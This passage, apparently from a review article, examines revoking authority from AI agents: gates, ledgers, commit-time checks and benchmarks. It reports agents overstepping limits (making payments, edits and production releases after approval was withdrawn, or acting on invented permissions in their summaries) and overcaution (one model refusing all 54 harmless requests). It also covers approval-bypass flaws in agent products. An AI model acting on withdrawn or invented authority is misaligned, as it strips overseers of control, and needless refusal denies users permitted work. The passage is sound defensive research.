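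Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool performs it. It holds actions awaiting approval and refuses any that a person has rejected, that it has already released, or that belong to a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. However, if a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool can still perform actions that SoundGate would have blocked.

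SoundGate also wouldn't have stopped Lena's queued payment if it had stood in front of the queue, because it would have released the payment into the queue at 09:35, five minutes before she cancelled. Stopping the payment after that would have required a barrier between the queue and the bank.

### Root-scoped quiescence

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a way to establish that a withdrawn authority can no longer cause anything new. It calls this state *root-scoped quiescence*. The root here is Lena's order, and everything done under other people's orders can continue. The procedure has four steps:

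1. **Retire the authority.** A central ledger gives each grant of authority a version number. At 09:40 it marks the current version of Lena's order as retired, and from then on nobody can use that version to issue or extend a permission. In the same operation, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under the order. The queued payment can still go through at this stage.
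2. **Place a barrier at every service that can act.** Each service starts refusing actions that rely on the retired version. It must do this at the *commit point*, the last moment at which it can still prevent an action from taking effect. For Lena's payment, that is where the worker hands the money order to the bank.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has its own identifier. For each one sent under Lena's order, there must be exactly one final record showing that the recipient accepted it, refused it at the barrier or let it expire.
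4. **Answer yes, no or undetermined.** A separate verifier examines the evidence and decides whether the retired authority can still produce an effect.

Barriers can't all appear at the same instant, so some actions may still go through after 09:40. Suppose the payment service installs its barrier at 09:40:03. If the worker sent a payment to the bank at 09:40:02, the service must issue a signed receipt for it, but it would refuse the same payment at 09:40:04. The service records its payments and its barrier in one ordered log, so nobody has to compare its clock with the ledger's.

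The third step is necessary because two services can both be idle while work remains between them. The purchasing agent's outbox may be empty because its message has just left, and the payment agent's inbox may be empty because the message hasn't arrived. Comparing totals isn't enough either, since a lost message and a duplicated one would cancel out. The verifier therefore compares individual identifiers and requires

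messages sent = messages on the ledger's fixed list = messages with a final record.

If the list contains m1, m2 and m3 but the recipients have records only for m1 and m3, the verifier can't answer yes.

The answer is *no* when there is evidence of a remaining danger, such as an open task or an action accepted after a barrier. The answer is *undetermined* when evidence is missing or contradictory. A known danger takes priority, so one open payment makes the answer *no* even if another service hasn't replied. Waiting longer does not change either answer to *yes*.

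The difference between "no" and "undetermined" affects what Lena's company should do next. If the payment is still in the queue, somebody can remove it. If the payment service doesn't reply, the money may or may not have gone. Zhou and Zhang likewise point out that a failed acknowledgement can leave a delivery uncertain. Until the company knows, it shouldn't tell anyone that the payment has stopped, and it shouldn't send a corrected payment, because the first might already have gone through.

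Like VERA's rule, the procedure lets a payment continue if a colleague has independently authorised it, but the service must first explicitly move the payment to the colleague's current authority without changing what it does. The procedure ends a payment that needed both managers' approval, whereas VERA's rule does not.

### What the tests cover

The paper tests a working version of this procedure with 17 cases. The most informative ones run the same scheduled action under three conditions. When the cancellation was only acknowledged, the action went ahead in both cases. It also went ahead when the ledger had retired the authority but the service had no barrier. When the authority was retired and the barrier was in place, the service refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart, and when a second process had loaded its data before the cancellation.

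All 17 outcomes matched those set beforehand, and a separately written checker agreed with every one. The checker also rejected all 44 run records that the researchers had altered. They had recalculated the hashes in these records, so the checker had to detect errors in the events rather than a broken hash.

These results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules. But the tests used local files and simulated services, and the "effects" were only entries in a record, so the tests can't show whether a real bank or MCP server would provide the evidence the procedure needs. Many probably wouldn't at present. An MCP server that returns only the required acknowledgement would always leave the answer undetermined.

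Like the gateway receipts, the guarantee depends on a complete register of services. The answer is "undetermined" if a listed gateway supplies no evidence, but it can be "yes" while a gateway missing from the register keeps making payments. Somebody therefore has to compare the register with the systems that can move money.

### Agents that have already used the information

Cancelled work can also affect agents that don't depend on Lena's authority. Suppose the planning agent wrote in a shared file that €18,000 would leave the account that day. A treasury agent reads this and prepares to move cash out of savings. Cancelling Lena's order doesn't stop the transfer, because the treasury agent is using its own standing permission.

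*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with faulty information instead of cancelled instructions. Its system records which agents read which outputs. When somebody flags an output as faulty, the system traces the later readers and blocks the actions that the output could affect.

In one experiment, a planner in a smart-home service issued a faulty schedule, and an assistant had been using it for 15 seconds when the alert came. Blocking the schedule at its source still allowed an average of 13 faulty lamp commands. Blocking every device command prevented the faulty ones but also stopped a separate automation agent that had never read the schedule. AIRLOCK blocked all the faulty lamp commands and allowed all ten of the automation agent's commands.

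Clearing the queues would have achieved little, because agents in the team's other workflows had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert came. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't yet run. AIRLOCK could find this work because the faulty output had been identified and every message and action passed through AIRLOCK's own software. A company whose agents also exchange information by ordinary email would have gaps in its record of messages.

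### Effects that a stop cannot undo

A barrier prevents later actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. If the bank accepted the €18,000 payment at 09:39, a "yes" at 09:45 means only that Lena's order can't cause another payment. To get the money back, the company has to ask the bank for a recall or the supplier for a refund. Both are new requests that others may refuse.

Information is even harder to take back. If the purchasing agent has sent the supplier a confidential price list, revoking the purchasing agent's access won't make the supplier or any other agent that has read the list forget the prices. Deleting the original file won't remove what an agent has copied into its notes.

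A company can, however, leave more time before an action becomes irreversible. The payment waited in the queue for 25 minutes, so it went through after Lena had cancelled it. But she cancelled with 20 minutes of that wait left, and a barrier in front of the bank could have stopped the payment in that time. If the payment agent had paid directly at 09:35, her cancellation would have come too late.

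## Checking authority at the moment of action

In the queued payment, the payment service checked Lena's order at 09:35 and relied on the result at 10:00. In computer security, this fault is called *time of check to time of use*, or TOCTOU. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its classic form. A program with special privileges checks that a user may open a certain file. Before the program opens the file, the user replaces it with a link to a protected one. The program then opens the protected file because the name it checked now points there.

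Agents widen this gap because a language model takes time to process what it reads before acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, and a change in between could make the later call wrong. In a set of workplace messaging tasks, the average gap between two such calls was 1.7 seconds.

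Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The price on the page rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding, and the "buy" button stayed where it was. All ten agents failed on at least one of the three kinds of change tested. Agents that read the page's underlying structure often avoided clicking the wrong element after the layout moved, but this didn't protect them from a changed price.

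Both teams shortened the gap. Jiang and colleagues monitored the page while the model planned, and cancelled the click if anything had changed. This cut the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. Lilienthal and Hong combined pairs of tool calls into single tools, which removed the model's reasoning step between them and cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.

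A shorter gap protects well against accidents, since a cancellation that arrives at a random moment is less likely to fall inside it, but it protects less well against somebody who can choose when to make the change. To close the gap, the check and the action have to be *atomic*, meaning that nothing else can happen between them. Suppose the payment service locks the record of Lena's order, confirms that it is open, hands the payment to the bank and then releases the lock. Her cancellation needs the same lock, so the system records it either before the check, and the service refuses to pay, or after the payment, and Lena learns that she is too late.

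Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each checks the balance before paying. If two agents see that €25,000 remains and each then pays an €18,000 invoice, they spend €36,000. Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should check the remaining amount and set aside what the agent needs in one indivisible step. If it is unclear whether a payment went through, the money should stay set aside until somebody finds out.

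### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, defines what the final check should cover. Under this proposal, called *commit-time authorisation*, a service may act only if at least one complete and current justification supports the exact action at the commit point. A justification has up to five parts:

| Part | What must be true | Lena's payment |
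|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody entitled to approve this exact action has done so, and the approval is still in force | Lena's order is open |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval haven't changed | The supplier's bank details are the ones she approved |
| Dependencies | Any work that must come first is complete | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | It pays €18,000 to this supplier for this invoice |
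| Eligibility | The route by which the request came is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run of the planning agent |

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, but it can omit any other part that doesn't matter for the action.

Let x be the current state together with the exact action, and C the set of justifications that the request relies on. Then

authorised(x, C) ⟺ some J in C passes every required test at x.

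The order of "some" and "every" matters because a single justification has to pass all the tests. If one justification fails, another that passes them all is enough. Lena's payment can still go ahead after she cancels if a colleague has separately approved it, as under VERA's rule. A company that wants both managers to agree would have to require both approvals in every justification.

The parts usually come from different sources. For example, the order system records whether Lena has cancelled, and the warehouse records whether the goods have arrived. Each signs a statement of what it has recorded. The agent can carry the identifiers of justifications, but it can't write or change the statements.

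Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, a program that collects these statements and picks the first complete justification. This decision is provisional because somebody may withdraw the approval before the change happens, so the service that makes the change must check again in the same atomic operation.

Tests on three small systems confirmed that the second check provides the safety. Each system handled four authorised and four unauthorised requests under each of four defences. Without any check, the systems made all 12 unauthorised changes. Checking the item again just before acting still allowed nine, including all three in which authority disappeared after the check. An atomic check inside each service stopped all 12, with or without CommitGate, and every defence allowed the 12 authorised changes. CommitGate's benefits are therefore practical, since different services can share its logic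 and it can report which part of a justification is missing. In later timing tests, it added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds on average to the approval step.

### Two invalid approvals that look like one valid one

It may seem enough to check that an approval is in force and, separately, that the facts are current. Santos-Grueiro's main example shows why it isn't. An agent wants to change the status of ticket 42 in a system that raises the ticket's version number after every edit:

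1. Somebody gives approval 3 for the change when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
3. Somebody gives approval 4 for the same change at version 8.
4. The approver revokes approval 4, but approval 3 stays in force.

The agent's request now has two justifications behind it:

| | Is the approval in force? | Is its version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it was for version 7 |
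| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
| What separate checks find | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

A service that checks each column separately will change the ticket. Both statements it relies on are genuine and current, but the only approval for version 8 has been revoked.

The remedy is a rule called *coherence*. Each signed statement names the justification it belongs to, and the service refuses to combine statements that name different ones. The service can still find and use a complete justification if one exists. In simpler systems, the approval itself can name the ticket's version, so the service can't mistake it for approval of another version.

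Other common checks fail in two simpler variations. If the approver revokes approval 3 while the ticket is still at version 7, a check on the version alone will pass. Web services often make this check with an If-Match condition, which allows an update only if the item hasn't changed. If the agent's request instead names ticket 99, a check for changes since the approval will pass, even though approval 3 doesn't cover that ticket.

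Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of the design in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the model, approvals, versions and dependencies can change between any two steps. If every change goes through the atomic check, each change has a complete justification when it happens. If issuers are also honest, every justification has a unique identifier, and the policy requires the version, then that justification also contains a live approval given at the current version.

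Lean also verified 20 counterexamples that show where these guarantees no longer hold. For instance, if an issuer uses the same identifier for two justifications, the mixed approval for ticket 42 can pass. The proofs are about a model, so they don't establish that the Python services follow it, that a service recovers properly from a crash, or that a company's policy lists the right facts.

### Faults in real products

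Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about approvals in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, three products whose agents can run commands on a user's computer. The makers have fixed all 17 faults. In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, the approval was right when given but stayed in force after something changed.

OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes a flaw in how OpenClaw recorded approvals to run commands. An OpenClaw operator can control several machines, called nodes, but the record of an approval didn't have to include the node. An approval to run a command on a test machine could therefore work on a different machine under the same operator. The fix stores the node's identity with the approval and blocks the command on any other node.

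NIST's *CVE-2026-35648 Detail* describes an approval that still took effect after a change, much like Lena's queued payment. OpenClaw queued commands for a node and didn't check them against the current policy on delivery, so a command could still run after the operator had tightened the policy to forbid it. OpenClaw now makes that check, but as Santos-Grueiro notes, the node runs the command slightly after delivery, so a small gap remains.

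For the 12 approvals that never matched the action, the products needed to compare the two more exactly. Checking later or more often would not have helped, because nothing had changed. Santos-Grueiro chose the 17 advisories under fixed rules, and 13 of them are about OpenClaw, so the collection can't show how common either fault is.

Some agent frameworks still don't recheck authority before acting. LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, lets a person approve a tool call and then runs it without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. Santos-Grueiro tested 23 runs in which the facts or the approval changed between the model's request and the tool's execution. LangChain carried out all 28 of the resulting unauthorized actions, while an adapter that added the missing checks refused them all. The model could not have prevented these actions, because LangChain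 gave it no turn after the facts changed.

In another LangChain test, all five models submitted two edits to the same ticket for approval at once, and both approvals were for version 7. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval was out of date under the test's policy without any outside interference. LangChain made the second edit anyway. It is debatable whether this is a fault, since a person who approves two edits together probably expects the first one to change the ticket.

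### Reservations between services

An atomic check is easy when one database holds both the approvals and the payments. But Lena's approval is in her company's order system, and the payment service may belong to another company. Neither system can lock the other's records. The payment service could check the order system just before it pays, but Lena might cancel between the check and the payment.

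Santos-Grueiro handles this with a *reservation*, a signed permission that works once and expires soon:

1. The order system checks that a complete justification exists for the payment.
2. It signs a reservation that names the approval, the exact payment, the versions of the policy and the invoice, an expiry time and a nonce.
3. The payment service checks that the reservation is genuine, matches the payment and hasn't expired, and that the versions are still current.
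4. It marks the nonce as used and makes the payment in one atomic operation.

Like a lease, a reservation lasts until it expires, even if Lena cancels in the meantime. Let τ be its lifetime and ε the largest error in either service's clock. In the worst case, the order system's clock is ε fast and the payment service's clock is ε slow. If the order system issues the reservation at true time t, it writes an expiry time of t + ε + τ. The payment service's clock doesn't reach that reading until true time t + τ + 2ε. The approval behind a payment can therefore be out of date by up to

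τ + 2ε.

If a reservation lasts ten seconds and the clocks are accurate to half a second, a payment can go through up to 11 seconds after the reservation is issued. If the order system issues the reservation at 09:39:55, the payment can go through as late as 09:40:06, six seconds after Lena cancels. A company that can't accept this delay needs reservations it can revoke, or a way for the two services to complete the transaction together.

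To compare the alternatives, Santos-Grueiro sent 300 requests from a LangGraph workflow to a ticket service that relied on a separate approval service. The If-Match check missed every withdrawn approval because the ticket itself hadn't changed. Checking both services again caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but not those withdrawn after the second check. Reservations blocked the request in both cases. In all these tests, however, the approval was withdrawn before the approval service had issued a reservation. In a smaller test of withdrawal during a reservation's life, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, due to expire at tick 12, and the approval was withdrawn at tick 11. The ticket service still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13, as the formula predicts.

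A shorter reservation reduces the delay but may expire before anyone can use it. With 16 client programs running at once, about 96% of 100-millisecond reservations led to a completed change, as did at least 99.69% of 300-millisecond ones. When a single program handled all 16 workers on a desktop computer, it took a median of 342 milliseconds to pass a reservation on, and almost all the 100-millisecond ones expired first. A language model might take several seconds over the same step, so ordinary code should request and use the reservation.

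Longer reservations don't help when several agents want to change the same item. If 16 workers hold reservations for version 7 of a ticket, the first change moves it to version 8 and the other 15 reservations become useless. In the tests, exactly one of the 16 workers succeeded, even with ten-second reservations.

### How agents respond when authority changes

A service wouldn't need to refuse so many actions if agents noticed changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using five models and 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a record. The instructions told each model to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the model first tried to prepare or make the change, the test program withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on, such as a record's version.

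The agent then received no signal, or a factual notice along with the result of its preparation, or no notice but a tool for checking the current status. Each model faced 36 changes under each arrangement, with services that didn't check authority. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task through an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool only | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
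|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's results cover the tasks unevenly.

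The figures for "no signal" overstate how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 cases, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task would do so without authority. The other 14 are a fairer test, because the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record or waiting for earlier work to finish. Gemma still made an unauthorised change in 13 of these, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

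Notices worked much better. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining unauthorised runs, it asked to prepare the change and to make it in the same message, so the notice came too late. To test whether the notices caused the improvement, Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the change. Sonnet's unauthorised completions fell from 29 to none across 34 pairs, and Gemma's fell from 32 to 8 across 32 pairs.

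The status tool helped only the model that regularly used it. GPT checked the status in 34 of its 36 runs and made two unauthorised changes. Sonnet checked in 12, and its unauthorised changes fell only from 30 to 22. A company that has to rely on the agent should therefore notify it of a change instead of waiting for it to ask.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and Singh, 2026) found a similar pattern in other tasks where a value changed after the agent had seen it. When booking clinic appointments, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs without help, 2 of 16 when reminded to check the source again, and 15 of 16 when the test displayed the new value. In an insurance task, however, the same model checked again without a reminder and succeeded in all ten runs, so whether an agent checks again seems to depend on the task as well as the model. *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change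 during the task, lists continuing with an outdated plan among the main causes of failure.

An explicit warning can make a model too cautious. In a simpler experiment, Santos-Grueiro told the models that a required fact was no longer valid and asked only whether to proceed. In 215 such cases, Gemma and Sonnet never proceeded, GPT proceeded in four, and Qwen proceeded in 207. But GPT also refused all 54 harmless requests, usually because it called for another check, which the experiment didn't allow.

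In a matching set of runs, the services checked authority as they made each change. The researcher's labels followed the same rule, so these runs inevitably had no unauthorised changes. The agents' next actions are more informative. In 42 of each model's 108 runs, there was a legitimate way to finish, such as completing an outstanding step or correcting the request. GPT found it in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable's 13 failures were all runs that Anthropic's filter had refused. In each model's other 66 runs, the only authorised option was to stop.

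### Full marks for unauthorised changes

A benchmark that measures only whether an agent finished its task will miss these failures. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) and added a permission that the account's owner could withdraw. When the permission was withdrawn just before the first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made an unauthorised change in all three runs. Qwen, which rarely finished these tasks, made one. The official scorer gave full credit to all 13 runs with unauthorised changes because it checks only the final state of the shop's database.

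No model could have seen such a late withdrawal, so the scoring is at fault. When a status query revealed the withdrawal, the same four models made no change. Qwen never queried the status.

The same kind of hidden failure occurred with coding agents. The models used the open-source agent software OpenHands and had to fix two old bugs in a popular Python library, test the result and publish it. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the release service withdrew that approval without telling the agent. When the service checked only the version of the code, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still published to production in all 12 of their runs. All of that code passed its tests, so counting completed tasks would have shown 12 successes.

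When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all 12 attempts. In 11 runs, the agent then published to staging, a test environment for which it had separate approval, and in one run it stopped. The instructions had named staging as the alternative, so we can't tell from this result whether agents would find a legitimate alternative by themselves. The instructions also named a command for checking the status, but none of the three models used it before trying to publish. Qwen and Gemma did not publish in 30 of their 32 runs, usually because they reached the run-length limit, so they provide little evidence either way.

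### What the check leaves out

These guarantees hold only if every action passes through the check, the policy names every relevant fact, and issuers are honest. A tool with its own connection to the bank can bypass the check and pay Lena's invoice, just as it could bypass Khan's SoundGate.

A policy can easily leave out a relevant fact. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes an OpenClaw fault in which an approval covered the command to run a script but not the script's contents. Someone could get approval for a harmless script and rewrite it before it ran. On 7 March 2026, OpenClaw began comparing some kinds of script with a copy saved at the time of approval. A day later, a maintainer found that scripts for two other programs, Bun and Deno, still had no saved copy. OpenClaw extended the check to both on 9 March.

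In one test in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) examined 4,403 actions that became invalid because conditions changed after the initial check. A verifier that didn't check again allowed all of them. One that only compared the action with the approval allowed 61%, and one that only checked the authority and related state allowed 39%. Shu's full verifier blocked all of them and allowed all 5,899 actions that were still valid.

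The same verifier did worse on a broader set of 2,560 attacks from *CONTINUITY* (2026), a rival design. It allowed 25% of them to take effect, mostly because it didn't record facts such as where data had come from. CONTINUITY stopped them all, but its designers had built the attacks around the facts their own system checks. When Santos-Grueiro tested CONTINUITY on the ticket example, it applied an approval for version 7 to a ticket at version 8. Shu's reconstruction of Santos-Grueiro's design allowed 45% of the 2,560 attacks, though Santos-Grueiro objects that the reconstruction used a different policy. Each design left out facts that the others treated as necessary to check.

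A policy can also tie an approval to too many facts. Santos-Grueiro tried tying approvals to a counter that rose whenever anything in the service changed. The services then refused all nine harmless requests in that test, but allowed all nine when approvals were tied only to the relevant facts. Cursor originally checked too little. It let a user approve a tool's configuration by name, so an attacker could later replace the command behind that name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported the fault in *CVE-2025-54136* and found that, after the fix, even an added space requires a new approval.

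Even a complete policy relies on accurate records. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) warns that a gate that enforces recorded state will refuse correct actions when the record is wrong. Such a gate can also allow incorrect actions. If Lena cancels by telling only the planning agent, and that agent doesn't update the order system, her order is still recorded as open and the payment goes through.

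## Superseded instructions in an agent's own context

The planning agent received Lena's cancellation at 09:40 and never passed it on. A software fault could explain this, but so could the way a language model processes instructions. The model selects each action based on all the text in its context window. By 09:41 that text contained both the order to pay and the cancellation, and the model had to determine which one still applied.

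The agent's earlier work also stays in its context. Suppose Lena had first asked for payment today, and the planning agent had concluded it needed an express transfer. If she then says Friday will do, nothing deletes "use an express transfer" from the plan. The agent could correctly change the date and still pay the express fee.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu et al., 2026) tested a very simple form of this problem. Two small models were given a question and four numbered statements, and were told that higher-numbered statements replaced lower ones. When the current answer appeared with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated answer.

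However, many of the outdated answers were true in the real world, and the current ones were false. One test named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and then changed the author to Thomas Kyd. The models may have preferred what they had learned in training, which wouldn't happen with Lena's invoice.

### How INTENTFLUX changes a request

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied longer conversations with a benchmark called INTENTFLUX. They started with tasks that already had a grader, such as writing a program or querying a database, and converted each one as follows:

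1. They split the task into separate requirements.
2. They gave some requirements a different value at first, such as another programming language, for the user to replace later.
3. They added requirements for the user to withdraw later, keeping only those that would change the grade if the agent obeyed them.
4. A language model played the user. It made the changes one at a time, then asked for the final answer without repeating the current requirements.
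5. The original grader marked the answer.

In a larger set of tasks that the researchers used to calibrate the difficulty, hard conversations averaged about two replaced values and two or three withdrawn requirements over 37 turns. The table shows the share of 125 test tasks that each model got fully correct:

| Model | Single request | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
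| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

The single-request scores look low because 42 of the tasks involved describing data or summarising text, and these counted as solved only if the answer got a perfect mark. Gemini never got a perfect mark on them, and if Claude Opus 4.7 didn't either, it solved 74 of the other 83 tasks from a single request but only 23 in a hard conversation.

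A model can drop an old requirement and still give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models often left out withdrawn requirements, but in tasks that involved calling a software function, a common error was to put the replacement value in the wrong field.

### What the length of the conversation explains

Hard conversations are also long, and length alone may make models do worse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final request in the first message, then filled the rest of the conversation with messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had the same number of turns as those in which the request changed, and a similar amount of user text.

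The model's average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 for a single request, 0.734 for the padded conversation and 0.469 for the changing one. Padding accounts for only 0.044 of the 0.309 drop, which rules out length as the main cause. In arithmetic, however, padding alone lowered the score from 0.952 to 0.667, the same as in changing conversations.

The control doesn't completely isolate the effect of old requirements, because it also puts every current requirement in one message. In a changing conversation, the model has to gather them from several messages, which can be difficult by itself. Tack, Laban and Neville found in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) that when a user revealed details gradually without changing any, GPT 5.5's success on search tasks fell from 65% to 46%. When the user revised two details, it fell only to 61%.

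### Why summaries and lists only partly help

Condensing the conversation barely helped. On medium-difficulty conversations, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 with the full history, 0.354 with Deep Agents, which keeps a running summary, and 0.392 with OpenHarness, which compresses the history in two stages. A summary of Lena's messages could still include both payment dates. It could also keep "use an express transfer" but omit the reason, so the agent couldn't tell that the conclusion was out of date.

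Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, STATEFORGE, uses a second model to maintain a list of current requirements. After each user message, this second model deletes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. STATEFORGE gives the answering model the list just before the user's latest message, and also checks the format of the final answer. With STATEFORGE, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.467.

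To find out how much of the remaining loss came from mistakes in the list, the researchers gave the model a perfect list before the final answer. The score reached 0.549, still well below the 0.778 for a single clear request, so the perfect list recovered less than half of the loss (0.182 of 0.411). The model had exactly the right requirements, but it still had the whole conversation, including the old requirements and any work based on them. The rest of the loss must come from how the model uses the list alongside this old material.

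Tack and colleagues found that restating the full current request at every turn narrowed the gap. On database tasks in which the user switched to a different task twice, it raised GPT 5.5's success rate from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single request. In a separate INTENTFLUX test with live tools, restating the request at the end removed the loss in partial credit, but the share of fully correct results was 19% with or without the restatement.

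The tracker's list may not work better than an ordinary recap. When Zhang and colleagues reran the comparison with the same number of model calls and the same text budget, STATEFORGE scored 0.428 and a neutral recap scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A more drastic remedy is to start a new conversation containing only the current request. But the agent would then lose its record of what it had already done, including whether it had paid the supplier.

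### False permissions in an agent's own summaries

Many agents restart when their context window fills up. The model writes a summary, the software discards most of the history, and the agent continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether these summaries contain permissions that nobody gave.

In Chu's simulated office and coding tasks, a ledger recorded which actions were allowed and which needed approval. Two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 checked suspicious summaries against it. On one set of tasks kept for testing, they confirmed a false permission in 1 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B (0.1%) and 14 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b (1.3%). False restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. The true rates may be higher, because a simple program chose which summaries the Claude readers saw. Chu also checked 60 items from an earlier set and found more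 errors than the readers had.

In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and the successor agent renamed the folder in two of four runs. Of the 42 summaries with false permissions in the main test sets, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone who had no power to approve the action.

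Chu then tested whether the false permissions caused unauthorised actions. Each test restored the task to the moment of the summary and reran the successor with neutral filler in place of the false permission. The number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120. The number was 25 when Chu replaced other sentences instead, and zero when the successor had the full history.

Chu decided to combine those 120 runs after seeing the data, and half of them reused summaries from an earlier test. The study's analyses therefore deserve different degrees of trust:

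| Change | Result | When Chu planned the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove false restrictions, first test set | Requests for approval: 126 to 119 of 148 runs, not significant | Before the runs |
| Remove false restrictions, second set | Requests for approval: 121 to 106 of 156 runs | After the first result, before the new runs |
| Remove false permissions, second set | Unauthorised actions: 11 to 1 of 60 runs | After the first result, before the new runs |
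| Remove false permissions, two sets combined | Unauthorised actions: 24 to 7 of 120 runs | **After seeing the data** |
| Remove false permissions, later set | Unauthorised actions: 17 to 11 of 48 runs | Exploratory, not in the advance plan |
| Reword the instructions about approval | Summaries with false restrictions: 1.8% to 0.3% | Before the runs |

The combined result is reasonable evidence that a false permission can cause an unauthorised action, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens. All ten summaries where the edit helped came from gpt-oss-20b and covered only four kinds of task. The smaller fall in the later set could be due to chance.

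The evidence for the rewording is stronger. The original instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. Agents then invented far fewer restrictions but still asked for required approvals about as often as before. Unauthorised actions did not become significantly more or less common.

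### Changes halfway through a web task

When an agent works in a browser, an old instruction can also remain in a partly completed web form. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university. Partway through, the user asked for a different starting point, but the agent left the old one in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route.

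That example comes from InterruptBench, which interrupts 165 web tasks with an added, corrected or withdrawn detail. The interruption normally comes 60% of the way through the agent's original sequence of actions. After a correction, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 89 tasks and Mistral Large 3 completed 29. After a withdrawal, Claude completed 85 and Mistral completed 32.

These results combine the effect of the interruption with the ordinary difficulty of the tasks, because the researchers didn't test the same agents with the final request from the start. In the comparison runs, the agents never received the new information. Opus completed 4 tasks without the correction but 50 without the withdrawal, since an agent can often satisfy the final request while obeying an unnecessary condition.

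The effect of timing is uncertain. Opus completed 57% of tasks when interrupted 80% of the way through, but 47% when interrupted at 20%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models do worse when interrupted late. But their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four interruption points, which is probably a copying error.

### Outdated long-term memories

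Some agents store facts between conversations, and a later message may make a stored fact wrong without mentioning it. Suppose the planning agent has stored "pay invoice 4471 on delivery", and Lena says the next day that the company is sending the goods back. The agent should realise that the stored instruction no longer holds, even though she hasn't explicitly cancelled it.

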